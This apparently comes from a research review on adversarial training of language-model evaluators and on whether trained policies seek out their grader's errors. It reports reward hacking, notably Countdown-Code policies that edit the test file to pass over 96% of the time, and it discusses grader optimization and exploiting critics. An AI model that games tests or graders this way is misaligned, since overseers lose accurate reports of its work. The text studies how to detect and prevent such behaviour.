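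Updating the discriminator prevented a runaway increase in length, but not a moderate one. On the main test set, the 14-billion-parameter student's answers grew from an average of 322 tokens to 439, while the teacher's averaged 329. All five students ended up with longer answers than the teacher's, although length is an easy way to tell the two apart. GPT-4o scored the answers, and if it gives longer ones higher scores, part of GAD's measured improvement may come from length. Human judges also preferred GAD's answers to those of the original and the fine-tuned models, with win rates above 50% and loss rates below 30% in almost all comparisons, but they may favour longer answers too.

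### Labels for authorship and labels for correctness

Chi and colleagues trained both of their discriminators on provenance labels, so their experiment cannot show how much the labels matter. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) tested this with an evaluator for written-out solutions to reasoning problems. Its method, R-AIRL, updates the evaluator throughout training and trains the policy on the evaluator's scores.

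R-AIRL labels a policy solution as positive if its final answer matches the expert's, whereas labeling by provenance would make every policy solution negative. It adds negative examples by corrupting expert solutions, for instance by changing a number or replacing a plus sign with a minus.

The next table shows the correct score for each kind of solution, assuming the expert is always right and the writing style always reveals the author.

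| Kind of solution | Provenance labels | Answer agreement | Answer agreement with corrupted expert solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's style, right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expert's style, wrong | No examples | No examples | 0 |
| Policy's style, right | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Policy's style, wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When solutions are labeled by provenance, the policy's right and wrong solutions get the same score, so training can teach the policy the expert's style but not how to get more answers right. Labeling by answer agreement separates right solutions from wrong ones, but style still helps predict the label because every example in the expert's style is positive. Once the corrupted solutions are added, style no longer helps.

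Fanconi and colleagues compared the labels using a 3-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. The model solved 31% of the problems after training with provenance labels and 56% with answer agreement. Adding corrupted solutions to answer agreement left this figure at 56–58% but made the evaluator better at choosing among sampled solutions. Choosing the highest-scoring solution instead of a random one added 4 percentage points with provenance labels, 8 with answer agreement alone and up to 18 with answer agreement and corruptions. The evaluator kept learning under both kinds of label, so updating alone could not make up for labels that did not depend on correctness.

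Fanconi and colleagues' method compares solutions with the expert's answer, which gives the same information as a checker if that answer is right. The result is therefore better evidence for correctness labels than for learning from demonstrations alone, although they describe the method as free of external verifiers because no separate program checks the answers. Rewarding correct answers directly gave higher accuracy than R-AIRL in all nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 89.0% with direct rewards, 85.8% with R-AIRL and 70.1% with ordinary fine-tuning on the expert's solutions.

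The 85.8% came from an evaluator that scored only the end of each solution. When it scored every token, accuracy fell to 38.4%. Fanconi and colleagues attribute such failures to the evaluator's mistakes on individual tokens, which make the reward noisy. They warn that the learned reward can rise, or the evaluator's accuracy can fall towards 50%, without lasting improvement in the answers. In an ideal GAN, 50% accuracy means that the generator has matched the data. Here it can also mean that the policy has learned to fool the evaluator, so developers need a separate measure of correctness to tell which has happened.

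### A discriminator combined with a program's check

For some tasks, a program can check whether an output works but not whether it has other qualities that people value. A model trained only to pass software tests may fix a small bug by rewriting the whole program. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, add a discriminator that compares the policy's outputs with demonstrations. In their method, VARL, the reward is a product:

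$$R(x,y) = c(x,y)\; D(\phi(y))$$

The check $c$ is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. The function $\phi$ selects the discriminator's input, such as the final code without the reasoning that led to it. An output that fails gets no reward, however human it looks, so the discriminator only needs to compare demonstrations with policy outputs that passed.

On a set of Python bugs, VARL raised the share of correct fixes from 50% to 65% and kept edits about as small as those of human programmers. Training on the tests alone reached similar accuracy but produced much larger edits, even though the prompt told the model not to rewrite everything. Training on the discriminator alone kept edits small but did not improve accuracy. As in the GSM8K experiment, the policy learned from provenance labels what demonstrations look like, but not how to be correct.

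In a second task, Countdown-Code, the policy must combine a few numbers to reach a target and return both its solution and the file that tests it, so it can cheat by editing the test. Policies trained on the test alone cheated more than 96% of the time, at all three strengths of KL penalty that the researchers tried. With VARL, the rate was 1%, and the share of problems solved honestly rose from 20% to 60%, close to the result of training on a test that the policy could not edit.

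Cheating briefly increased around step 30 of VARL's training and fell back to near zero. Damani and colleagues suggest that the discriminator learned to recognise cheating as machine-made once it became common. Updating the discriminator in this way would produce this pattern, but the evidence is indirect because they did not compare VARL with a version whose discriminator was frozen.

### Rare faults and rare improvements

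The demonstrations for Countdown-Code came from another language model, o4-mini, and 10% of them cheated. This makes VARL's low rate of cheating surprising. If the discriminator could see only whether a solution cheats, the formula for the best GAN discriminator would give these scores:

| Share of the policy's passing outputs that cheat | Score for cheating | Score for an honest solution |
|---|---|---|
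| 1% | 0.91 | 0.48 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50% | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| 96% | 0.09 | 0.96 |

Such a discriminator would reward cheating until it was as common as in the demonstrations. The real discriminator must have behaved differently, perhaps because the policy's cheating did not look like o4-mini's. VARL's protection may therefore have depended on details of this task, and Damani and colleagues caution that the method will not always prevent reward hacking.

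The same calculation applies if the rare 10% are better solutions. Suppose the better method always passes the check and the common method passes half the time. If half of the policy's passing outputs use the better method, that method earns 0.17 per attempt and the common one earns 0.32 (half of 0.64). The two rewards are equal when the better method makes up about 26% of passing outputs, so training would push any higher share back down towards 26%. A discriminator therefore limits improvements on the demonstrations in the same way as it limits exploits.

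Damani and colleagues also tried adding the check's result to the discriminator's score instead of multiplying the two. This made little difference to bug fixing but performed substantially worse on Countdown-Code. Adding can reward cheating more than honest attempts. For example, suppose every cheating solution passes the check, which scores 1, and gets 0 from the discriminator, while honest attempts pass 20% of the time and get 0.5 from the discriminator. Adding gives cheating a reward of 1 and honest attempts an average of 0.7, whereas multiplying gives them 0 and 0.1.

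| Reward | Cheating | Honest attempt, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Product | 0 | 0.1 |

Adding the two evaluators' scores gives the policy a higher reward for cheating, even though the discriminator detects it every time. If the scores are multiplied instead, a score near zero from either evaluator can cancel the reward for an output that exploits the other.

### When another language model is the judge

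VARL's third task was story writing, where no program can check quality, so a language model, Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, compared each story with a human-written one. Policies trained only on its verdicts learned to repeat features that won comparisons. More than half of their stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of the human stories, and about 30% were overwritten. VARL's stories stayed closer to the human ones in tone and variety. Their win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, slightly below the rate for policies trained only on the verdicts.

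Using a different model, GPT-5.5, to produce these win rates guards against a policy that has learned the quirks of one judge, but not against preferences that both models share. GPT-5.5 also classified the stories' tone and style, so language models supplied the training reward, the win rates and the measure of similarity to human writing.

Damani and colleagues gave the discriminator short descriptions of each story's plot, style and tone, written by Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, instead of the full text. When given the full text, it relied heavily on length, and the length of the policy's stories swung up and down during training, much like the toy GAN's output. Training was steadier with the descriptions, but the discriminator cannot penalise a fault that they leave out.

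### Exploitation despite a discriminator that keeps learning

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy trained to play chords along with a live melody. Part of its reward came from frozen models that had learned which chords belong with which melodies. Policies trained on this reward tended to repeat a few safe chords, so the researchers added a discriminator that compared the policy's chord sequences with those in real songs, and kept updating it.

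Over three training runs, the discriminator raised a measure of variety, roughly the effective number of distinct patterns, from 20.9 to 25.5. Real songs scored 27.9. The share of melody notes that fitted the chord rose from 47.7% to 49.7%, a difference not much larger than the variation between runs. Twelve musicians who played with the system rated it significantly higher than an older one for adapting quickly and giving them a sense of control. The older system had trained on less data and without a bonus for varied output, so we can't tell from these ratings how much difference the discriminator made.

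A discriminator does not always increase variety. In a toy experiment by Chi and colleagues, the teacher's outputs formed several clusters, but the student could represent only one. Ordinary fine-tuning spread the student's outputs across all the clusters, while GAD concentrated them where the student could match the teacher well. Wu and colleagues' discriminator increased variety because the frozen reward had reduced variety below the level in the data.

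The music system's reward also included fixed penalties for invalid output, long silences, early endings and repetition. When Wu and colleagues removed all four, the policy exploited the remaining rewards with sequences that were not valid music. For instance, the sequences held chords that had not been started. The discriminator was still part of training, and this error gave it an obvious sign of machine-made output because valid songs never contain it. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output made the sequences valid again.

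A likely reason is that the music system adds its rewards together. With $D$ for the estimated probability that a sequence is real, the discriminator contributes

$$R_{\text{adv}} = -\log(1 - D)$$

which cannot fall below zero. A policy that the discriminator always recognises loses this bonus but keeps whatever it gains from the frozen models.

The update rule may also have contributed. After a warm-up period, the discriminator trained only when the recent average of $R_{\text{adv}}$ exceeded 1, which corresponds to a $D$ of about 0.63. If the policy's outputs no longer passed as real, the discriminator therefore stopped training too. In the main experiment, the discriminator was updated 27 times during the last 800 policy updates, so it was frozen for about 97% of them. These occasional updates were apparently enough to preserve variety while the fixed penalties were in place.

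### Keeping the two networks evenly matched

All four systems needed measures to stabilise training, and these are informative about how the policy and the evaluator affect each other.

| System | Warm-up | Pace of the evaluator's updates | Stored outputs from earlier policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAD | One epoch for both networks | One per policy update | No |
| R-AIRL | 250 steps for the evaluator | Three per policy update | The 50 most recent batches |
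| VARL | 20 steps for the evaluator | Only while its accuracy on the newest outputs is below 80% | Half recent, half from the whole of training |
| Music | One evaluator update per five policy updates, for 200 steps | Only while the policy's realism reward is above a threshold | No |

R-AIRL speeds up the evaluator's learning because the policy exploits the errors of an evaluator that learns too slowly. VARL and the music system instead limit the evaluator, because one that becomes too good at recognising the policy's outputs gives them all similarly low scores and no longer indicates which are better.

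Chi and colleagues observed both problems when they removed parts of the warm-up for a 7-billion-parameter student. The student scored 50.8 with the full procedure and 49.2 with ordinary fine-tuning. Without the discriminator's warm-up, it scored 49.0 because the discriminator's feedback was not informative enough. Without the student's warm-up, it scored 49.7, which the researchers attribute to the discriminator telling student from teacher too easily.

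In Chi and colleagues' experiment, students scored slightly lower when trained against a larger discriminator. A 3-billion-parameter student's score fell from 48.9 to 47.8 when the discriminator had 7 billion parameters instead of 3 billion, and a 7-billion-parameter student's score fell from 50.8 to 50.5 when the discriminator's size was doubled. These differences are small, but they suggest that a discriminator can become good enough at its task to hurt the policy, as one would expect if their objectives conflict. By contrast, larger reward models withstood more optimisation in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

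The stored outputs in VARL address cycling, where the policy returns to an old fault. This can happen because a discriminator trained only on recent outputs can stop detecting that fault. Stored samples did not work in Pfau and Vinyals's GANs, but VARL mixes stored outputs with recent ones. Old solutions are less of a problem in R-AIRL, because a solution that disagreed with the expert's answer still disagrees with it a hundred steps later.

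Fanconi and colleagues limited the reward that any one token could earn to stabilise training, but this did not improve accuracy, which was between 52% and 58% across the limits they tried and 58% with no limit. Damani and colleagues say that engineering reduced but did not eliminate the instability of adversarial training in VARL.

### A generator rewarded for deception

An evaluator can also learn from correctness labels while facing a deliberate opponent. In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained an evaluator that judges each step of a mathematical solution. A generator takes a correct step and tries to turn it into a wrong one that the evaluator will accept. An automatic oracle, which is not a language model, decides whether the new step is wrong by comparing it with a reference solution.

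| Oracle's label for the step | Evaluator's verdict | Generator's reward | Evaluator's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | +1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | +1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | +1 |
| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator's objective is more explicitly adversarial than in a GAN, but the evaluator's task is closer to a critic's, because the correct verdict on a step depends on the mathematics and doesn't change as the generator improves. Unlike an ideal GAN discriminator, this evaluator should remain useful after training, since the generator's best attempts are difficult examples of a fixed task.

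Half of the evaluator's training data consisted of correct steps from the reference solutions, and half came from current and earlier versions of the generator. Juneja and colleagues then used the evaluator to guide other language models through mathematics problems by choosing among up to five candidates for each step. They compared it with ReST-MCTS, which trains a step evaluator on data from a search over possible solutions.

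On MATH500, the benchmark closest to the training data, the new evaluator tied with ReST-MCTS for one of the four models it guided and did slightly worse for the other three. It did better on most of the less familiar benchmarks. On OlympiadBench, for example, it raised one model's accuracy from 84.3% to 89.4%. This suggests that training against the generator helped the evaluator recognise new kinds of error.

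The size of the overall improvement is less certain. Juneja and colleagues report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing evaluator, but some of their published averages do not match the individual scores. For Gemma-3-27B, they give averages of 85.2 and 72.6, whereas the five benchmark scores average 81.8 and 79.9. When the averages are recalculated from the individual scores, the advantage over ReST-MCTS is between 1.8 and 2.9 points for each of the four models.

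These tests also did not train the guided models on the evaluator's scores. Choosing among five candidates puts much less pressure on an evaluator than thousands of policy updates, so the results do not show how easily a policy trained to maximise the evaluator's scores could exploit it.

The oracle limits the evaluator's accuracy because it relies on measures such as similarity to the reference solution, matching numbers and the order of operations. It could therefore label a valid step "wrong" because its form is unusual. If the evaluator rightly accepts that step, the generator earns +1 and the evaluator loses a point. Training thus rewards the generator for exploiting the oracle's errors instead of the evaluator's, and teaches the evaluator to reject valid but unusual reasoning.

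Juneja and colleagues offer a proof that training of this kind converges if KL and entropy terms make each player's payoff strongly concave in its own strategy, which means that the payoff curves downwards around a single best choice. That condition is not enough in general. Suppose one player chooses $x$ to maximise $-\tfrac{1}{2}x^2 + 2xy$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximise $-\tfrac{1}{2}y^2 + 2xy$. If each player follows its own gradient, then

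$$x' = -x + 2y, \qquad y' = -y + 2x$$

Both payoffs satisfy the condition, and neither player has a reason to leave $x = y = 0$. But if both players start at the same value slightly above zero, $x' = x$ and they move away from zero exponentially. The added terms must also be strong enough to outweigh the players' effects on each other. The researchers do not claim that their networks reach an equilibrium in practice.

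### Reward models trained on attacks in advance

Developers can also try to remove a reward model's weaknesses before the policy trains on it. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, do this for reward models and for the models that rank search results. They make small changes to a text that should not improve it, and penalise the model if its score rises. For an answer $y$ and an altered version $\tilde{y}$, the added loss is

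$$w\,\max\left(0,\; r_\psi(x,\tilde{y}) - r_\psi(x,y)\right)^2$$

where $w$ sets the penalty's weight. If an irrelevant sentence raises an answer's score from 1.0 to 1.5, the loss grows by $0.25w$. If the score stays the same or falls, the loss does not change.

The alterations include misspellings, swapped words and unrelated sentences. Some attacks use the model's gradient to find the replacement tokens that raise the score most. Another method shifts the tokens' numerical representations in the direction that most increases the model's loss.

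Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others, while combining methods gave stronger protection. This matters for RLHF because a policy can find attacks that developers did not think of. They report that reward models trained with the combined method reduced reward hacking and produced better-aligned language models. They also found that weak attacks can make a model look more robust than it is. In their tests of altered wording, they tried up to 512 rounds of edits with 256 candidates in each, or about 131,000 versions of a single text.

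Developers can train a policy to find attacks instead of listing them in advance. According to Tamber and colleagues, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) do this in Adv-RM by training an adversarial policy to write poor answers that the reward model scores highly. Those answers then become new training examples. The search can find faults that no list of edits covers, but developers still need a way to establish that the answers are poor, because the reward model's scores cannot show this.

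An unrelated sentence or a misspelling almost never improves an answer, so it is easy to tell whether the original or the edited version should score higher. But a penalty on altered text would not lower the inflated score in the earlier example of the weak business plan, because the flattering answer was not a damaged copy of the honest one. Correcting that score would take a comparison in which someone recognised the flattery and preferred the honest answer.

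## Whether the trained policy itself searches for evaluator errors

Juneja and colleagues rewarded their generator for deceiving the evaluator, which gave it a direct incentive to learn where the evaluator fails. An ordinary policy gets no such reward. Training still moves it towards outputs that the evaluator overrates, but that doesn't imply that the trained policy, with its weights fixed, will search for more of them.

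DDPG's trained policy for the Hopper robot is a simple example of a policy that does not search for its critic's errors. The network maps the robot's position and movement to torques. The critic's gradient shaped the network's weights, but developers can delete the critic after training and the robot will move exactly as before. If the policy learned a way of hopping that the critic overrated, the robot will repeat it, but no part of the system computes what else the critic would have overrated.

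A policy can be said to aim at a result if, without further training, it switches to other actions when it learns that they would produce more of that result. A policy that aims at high evaluations would stop using a trick as soon as it learned that the grader no longer rewarded it, while a policy that used the trick out of habit would continue. FAR AI's *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a related distinction by rating a model's incentive to exploit a helper separately from its ability to do so.

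### A critic that overvalues blue diamonds

In a 2023 online debate about AI alignment, two participants disagreed about whether an actor-critic policy learns to seek out its critic's errors. One argued that it does, starting from how much information the critic's gradients carry. An agent trained on rewards alone learns slowly because a reward gives little information about which of its actions mattered. Gradients from a critic make learning much faster, but some of the information they carry is about the critic's weaknesses.

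Suppose the agent collects diamonds and its critic overvalues blue ones. The gradients push harder towards actions that obtain blue diamonds, and the proponent expected the policy network to develop many circuits related to blueness. If a sufficiently intelligent policy later found a bucket of blue paint, it might paint its diamonds. Training would already have built the relevant information into the policy's own weights, so it wouldn't have to inspect the critic's.

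The sceptic accepted that training uses the critic's outputs to optimise the policy, but denied that the policy itself optimises for those outputs. On this account, a policy responds to features of a situation that preceded positive feedback during training, rather than estimating the critic's score for each option. For example, an agent that learned to earn money by doing tasks might have a critic that would score counterfeiting just as highly. If the agent never counterfeited in training, the critic never gave feedback on it, so the policy acquired no tendency towards it.

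How well this reply works depends on whether the policy learns from the critic's scores or its gradients. If the policy has only produced colourless diamonds, it can't learn anything about colour from scores, but gradients push it towards blue diamonds before it has produced one. The sceptic's claim is therefore strictly true for scores but only roughly true for gradients, which reveal errors close to the policy's current outputs. Neither signal contains information about a distant error, such as an overrated counterfeiting scheme, so the policy could reach one only by generalising from what it has learned.

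The paint example also doesn't show what the policy has learned. There are at least three possibilities, and the policy would behave differently under each if the grader changed.

| What the policy learned | Blue paint is available | It learns that the grader now overrates red |
|---|---|---|
| A habit of picking up blue diamonds | Ignores the paint | Still picks up blue diamonds |
| A preference for diamonds that are blue | Paints them blue | Still paints them blue |
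| An aim of getting high evaluations | Paints them blue | Paints them red |

A policy that paints its diamonds blue has generalised the critic's error to a new situation, which is the harm the proponent feared. But the policy may value blueness without representing a critic. Only changing the grader distinguishes such a policy from one that aims at evaluations.

The policy imperfectly approximates what the critic values, and the critic imperfectly approximates what people want. The proponent's most general argument was that these two sets of errors would cancel exactly only by luck. That is probably true, but it supports only the conclusion that the policy will sometimes act on errors. The sceptic was objecting to the stronger claim that the agent will direct its effort at errors in its value function. An agent can direct its effort in many ways, and most of them have nothing to do with such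 errors.

### Whether a habit of exploitation survives correction

The two participants also disagreed about what happens when labels correct the critic. The proponent imagined a policy that finds a new error about every 100 training steps. The critic's inflated score reinforces whatever circuit led the policy to try something strange. People label the outcome as bad, and after about 50 steps the critic has learned to score it low. That ends the reinforcement, but the proponent held that the correction changes the critic without ever penalizing the circuit. After another 50 steps the policy finds a new error, and this intermittent reinforcement might be enough to keep it trying strange things.

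The sceptic replied that such a habit receives no net reinforcement, while the circuits for getting real diamonds receive plenty, so the habit's influence on decisions should keep shrinking.

A small calculation shows when each of them is right. Suppose honest work is worth 1 and an exploit is worth 0, but the critic scores each new exploit 5 until it is corrected. Zanette and Wainwright's update, which multiplies each action's probability by $e^{\eta Q}$, changes the odds of exploiting at every step by

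$$\Delta \log\frac{\pi(\text{exploit})}{\pi(\text{honest})} = \eta\left(Q(\text{exploit}) - Q(\text{honest})\right)$$

The difference in brackets is $+4$ while the error lasts and $-1$ afterwards. The table uses $\eta = 0.01$ and one new exploit every 100 steps.

| Steps until the critic is corrected | Factor by which the odds of exploiting change per 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 50 | 4.5 |
| 20 | 1 |
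| 10 | 0.61 |
| 0 | 0.37 |

The habit of exploiting the critic grows with the proponent's timing but dies out if the critic learns within 20 steps. A corrected critic scores the exploit below honest work, and the update then makes exploiting less likely, so the proponent was wrong that correction never penalizes the policy. The sceptic was also wrong to assume zero net reinforcement for these numbers, since the exploits' average score over the 100 steps is 2.5.

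The bottom row also describes a policy that learns from observed returns with the critic as a baseline. The inflated score does not affect the policy's average update, so the policy is penalized for the exploit from the start. The proponent suggested a similar remedy, giving the policy negative feedback whenever people reject an outcome that the critic scored highly, and expected this to discourage exploration.

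The calculation assumes that a single habit lies behind all the exploits. If each exploit depends on separate circuits, correcting the critic removes the exploits one at a time, and the policy has to learn the next one from scratch. The calculation also assumes that the critic's score for exploiting affects every update. A policy that learns only from sampled actions gets no feedback on a habit it has stopped using, so the habit could remain in the network at a low level, as the proponent feared.

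### What would make training produce an aim

cfoster0, in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, a collection of posts from a forum on AI alignment, separates two questions about a trained agent. One is how its motivations are structured, for example as a bundle of reflexes or as a single goal that governs everything else. The other is what those motivations are directed towards, which might be the criterion that training selected for or something that merely correlated with it.

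Imperfect labels are one reason training can favour a policy that optimises for the selection criterion itself. cfoster0 discusses the worry that an AI trained on such labels will learn the labelling process instead of the concept people had in mind. Suppose a reward model prefers the truly better answer in 950 of 1,000 pairs. A policy that always gives the better answer wins 950 of them, while one that gives whichever answer it predicts the reward model will prefer can win all 1,000, so training favours the second policy.

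This advantage exists only if the errors are predictable. If 5% of the labels were wrong at random, a policy's best strategy would be to give the better answer every time. A frozen reward model's errors are fully predictable in principle, because it always gives the same answer the same score. But the reward for predicting them is small in this example, and learning to model the evaluator may be much harder than learning to give good answers.

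Thane Ruthenis, another contributor to the forum, argues that variety in the training environment matters more. An agent with limited memory can't store a habit for every situation in a sufficiently varied environment, so it has to devise new ones. Training would then shape the process that devises them to serve the training objective. In RLHF, that objective would include the reward model's errors. Ruthenis expects the agent to end up pursuing a proxy for the objective, but a closer proxy as the environment becomes more varied.

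An agent might also work out what $R$ is and pursue it only as a means to some other goal. Ruthenis counts this as essentially pursuing $R$, since varied training leaves few situations in which the agent would behave differently, while cfoster0 counts it as still pursuing the other goal. An agent that pursues $R$ for its own sake and one that pursues it as a means would both reason about their evaluator, so researchers could not tell from such reasoning which kind they had found.

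Michael Cohen reaches a similar conclusion by assuming that a sufficiently advanced agent will form hypotheses about its environment, including where its rewards come from, at least as well as a person can. cfoster0 thinks this assumption is plausible but insufficient, because a monk can hypothesize that narcotics would feel intensely rewarding without wanting to take them.

Cohen replies that if a game-playing agent revises its idea of success according to how much reward it observes, and then pursues success, it is deliberately pursuing reward, whatever its ultimate motive. That is true, but the monk doesn't revise an idea of success this way, and Cohen's assumption about forming hypotheses doesn't imply that a trained policy will.

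### Agents that aim at a grader's output

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, uses the term "grader optimization" for an agent that aims for a high output from an evaluator. Suppose a developer wants diamonds and builds an agent to find the plan that a diamond-grader rates highest. A plan that fools the grader serves this agent at least as well as a plan that makes diamonds, so the agent has a reason to look for such plans. An agent that values diamonds has no such reason, even if it also estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, because a plan that only inflates the estimate would leave it with fewer diamonds.

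Turner limits the argument to what motivates an agent, and warns developers against designing one to treat the grader's output as its goal. Grading a policy's outputs during training does not by itself produce such an agent, so the argument does not rule out every use of a critic or a reward model.

Valuing the outcome gives limited protection. The proponent in the debate about blue diamonds showed this with two ways an agent could deceive itself about having a million dollars. It could tamper with its own senses so that it seemed to see the money. An agent that values money would reject this plan because it can predict that it would have no money afterwards. It could also print counterfeit notes. If training has taught it that counterfeits are as good as real notes, it will predict the outcome correctly and be satisfied with it, even though the people who trained it would object.

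The proponent gave the example of imitation diamonds, which are far cheaper to make than real ones. An agent whose values cover both could get much more total value by making imitations. The sceptic answered that making imitations takes different steps, which training never rewarded. An agent that wants diamonds will look up how people make them or ask a jeweller, and will mostly find information about real diamonds. Further success with real diamonds will then strengthen its tendency to pursue them.

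To the proponent, this made the agent sound less intelligent than a person. Someone who values saving lives might think of uploading people's minds to a computer, although nothing in human evolution rewarded such a plan. The sceptic accepted that an intelligent agent could think of the imitations. They disagreed about whether the agent would compare plans by the value function's score, which would favour the easier imitations, or by how well the plans fit goals it had formed in training.

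Rohin Shah, also an alignment researcher, questions whether grader optimization is self-defeating. In his reply to cfoster0, he argues that an agent works against itself only if part of it suspects that the grader is mistaken. Without such a part, it pursues high grades. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximises an external reward signal. AIXI would not do better by its own standards if it stopped pursuing that signal.

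Shah argues that if part of the agent reflects on possible mistakes, it can ask whether its values are mistaken, just as it can ask whether its grader is. He thinks developers who try to instil values instead face the problems of grader optimization in a slightly different form. He would accept the conclusion that aiming an agent at a grader has problems, as long as it allowed that doing so might still be the best approach.

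Shah's argument concerns which design developers should choose, and it does not undermine Turner's prediction. AIXI may pursue its reward signal without inner conflict, but it would still take a plan that corrupted the signal if that plan yielded more reward. Even if the agent's behaviour is coherent by its own standards, that does not help a developer who wanted diamonds.

### Planning against a value function

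The sceptic's account fits a policy that reacts to its situation, but it fits less well if the agent consults an evaluator before it acts. Another contributor compared the two cases with human behaviour. A person who has learned to avoid heroin keeps avoiding it, even though their brain's reward system would rate it very highly if they tried it. But when people imagine an outcome before acting, the same system estimates how good it would be.

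A planning agent has a world model that predicts the outcome of each action and a value network that scores those outcomes. Monte Carlo tree search, for instance, explores many sequences of actions and favours those that score well. The proponent described an agent that takes the action with the highest expected score, and the sceptic agreed that this design optimises for its value function. The developers wrote that aim into the program, so it doesn't have to emerge from training.

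Suppose the value network scores ordinary plans correctly, the best of which is worth 1, but gives one strange plan a score of 10 when it is worth 0. A reactive policy that never encountered the strange plan will almost never carry it out, but a planner will choose it as soon as its search reaches it. Labels could correct the value network only after the agent had acted. The proponent expected such failures mainly after deployment, when new surroundings allow exploits that the training environment did not.

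The two participants also agreed about a softer kind of planner, which picks a whole course of events $h$ with probability

$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}}$$

where $U$ is the value function and the temperature $T$ sets how strongly the agent prefers high scores. The optimal RLHF policy tilts towards high scores in the same way, so here too one badly overrated plan can crowd out a million ordinary ones. Both participants concluded that $U$ would have to withstand adversarial inputs, and the sceptic took this as a reason not to build such agents.

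Turner makes the same recommendation about agents that try to pick the best of all possible plans. Such agents spend effort searching for inputs that break their own evaluations, then more effort defending against them. He would have the agent close off large parts of the search space. The proponent replied that developers who knew which parts to close off would already have solved half the problem. A planner with limited computing power will miss some overrated plans, but there's no reason it should miss them more often than good ones, and a planner with a better world model will find more of both.

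The sceptic preferred a planner that samples a limited number of candidates from a model of plans that worked before and picks the best. The sceptic compared this to sampling 10,000 images from a face generator and keeping the five that a face classifier scores highest. The sceptic expected those five to look like real faces, even though some images that look nothing like a face would score far higher. cfoster0 makes a related point about the "faciest possible" image, which is that setting a face generator's random input to zero gives an ordinary human face. Others in that discussion expected the image with the highest possible classifier score to look bizarre.

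This protection depends on how many candidates the planner draws. If one candidate in a million exploits an error, the chance of drawing at least one is:

| Candidates | Chance that at least one exploits the error |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

The proponent accepted that limited sampling could be safe below some threshold, but left open whether that threshold would be high enough in practice. Existing experiments suggest that the threshold varies. In Gao and colleagues' best-of-$n$ tests, every candidate came from the original language model, yet the gold score eventually fell as $n$ grew. These exploits were not extremely rare, because ordinary answers already differed in features that the reward model overrated. BCQ, which samples actions in a similar way, worked well as long as it adjusted the sampled actions only slightly.

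### Evidence from trained policies

Most experiments on exploitation measured what happened while the policy was still learning, so they can't show whether the trained policy searches for evaluator errors. Gao and colleagues provide indirect evidence. If language models searched for errors in their reward model, a more capable one should find more of them, but the larger of their two policies exploited the reward model no more than the smaller one. This result is little evidence about far larger models trained to reason at length.

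Damani and colleagues' Countdown-Code policies look more like agents trying to get a good grade, because they edited the file that tested their solutions. But a policy that had learned to write an easy test whenever it saw this kind of task would do the same. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to try the policy on a task where passing the check required a different trick.

Another example from the online discussion supports the opposite conclusion. One participant maintained that GPT-3, despite enormous training pressure to predict text accurately, would not choose the most predictable text if asked to select its own training data. This is a fair warning against inferring a network's aims from its training objective, but it is weak evidence about reinforcement learning, because GPT-3 learned to predict a fixed set of texts and its outputs did not affect which text came next in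 training.

Models that write out their reasoning may mention a grader, so researchers can look for such mentions as well as studying behaviour. A mention is most informative if it changes the answer, since a model may have picked up talk of graders from its training texts without acting on it. A model may also have learned to satisfy a grader without mentioning one.

### An experiment that would separate the two claims

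Researchers could plant a known error in a reward model and then vary what they tell a language model about its grader. They would train the reward model to overrate some harmless feature, such as a proverb at the end of an answer, and train the language model on its scores until the language model regularly added proverbs. They would then freeze the language model's weights and give it new kinds of task. Every prompt would ask for plain prose without decoration. Some prompts would mention no grader, some would say that a new grader favours numbered lists, and some would say that nobody will grade the answer.

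| What the policy learned | No grader mentioned | Grader favours lists | No grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| A habit or a preference for proverbs | Proverbs | Proverbs | Proverbs |
| An aim of getting high evaluations | Proverbs | Lists | Plain prose |

A model might also write lists because it follows the remark about the grader as if it were an instruction. To control for this, the researchers would need a comparison model that started from the same weights and was trained to imitate the exploiting model's answers, but never trained on the reward model's scores. The comparison model would pick up the proverbs and keep the original model's tendency to follow hints. If the model trained on scores switched to lists more often than the comparison model, training on those scores would be the likely cause.

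A harder version of the experiment would test whether the models search for errors. The reward model would have another error, and the researchers would remove every answer that triggered it from the training data. Both models could then submit a few drafts to the reward model before answering, with their weights still frozen. If the imitator triggered the hidden error in 1% of its answers and the other model did so in 3%, the researchers would need about 770 answers from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

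For a robot, the equivalent test is to replace the critic after training with one that has different errors. A DDPG policy will act as before, because it uses the critic only during training. A planner that uses the critic to compare outcomes will immediately start to favor actions whose outcomes the new critic overrates, even though its policy network hasn't changed.
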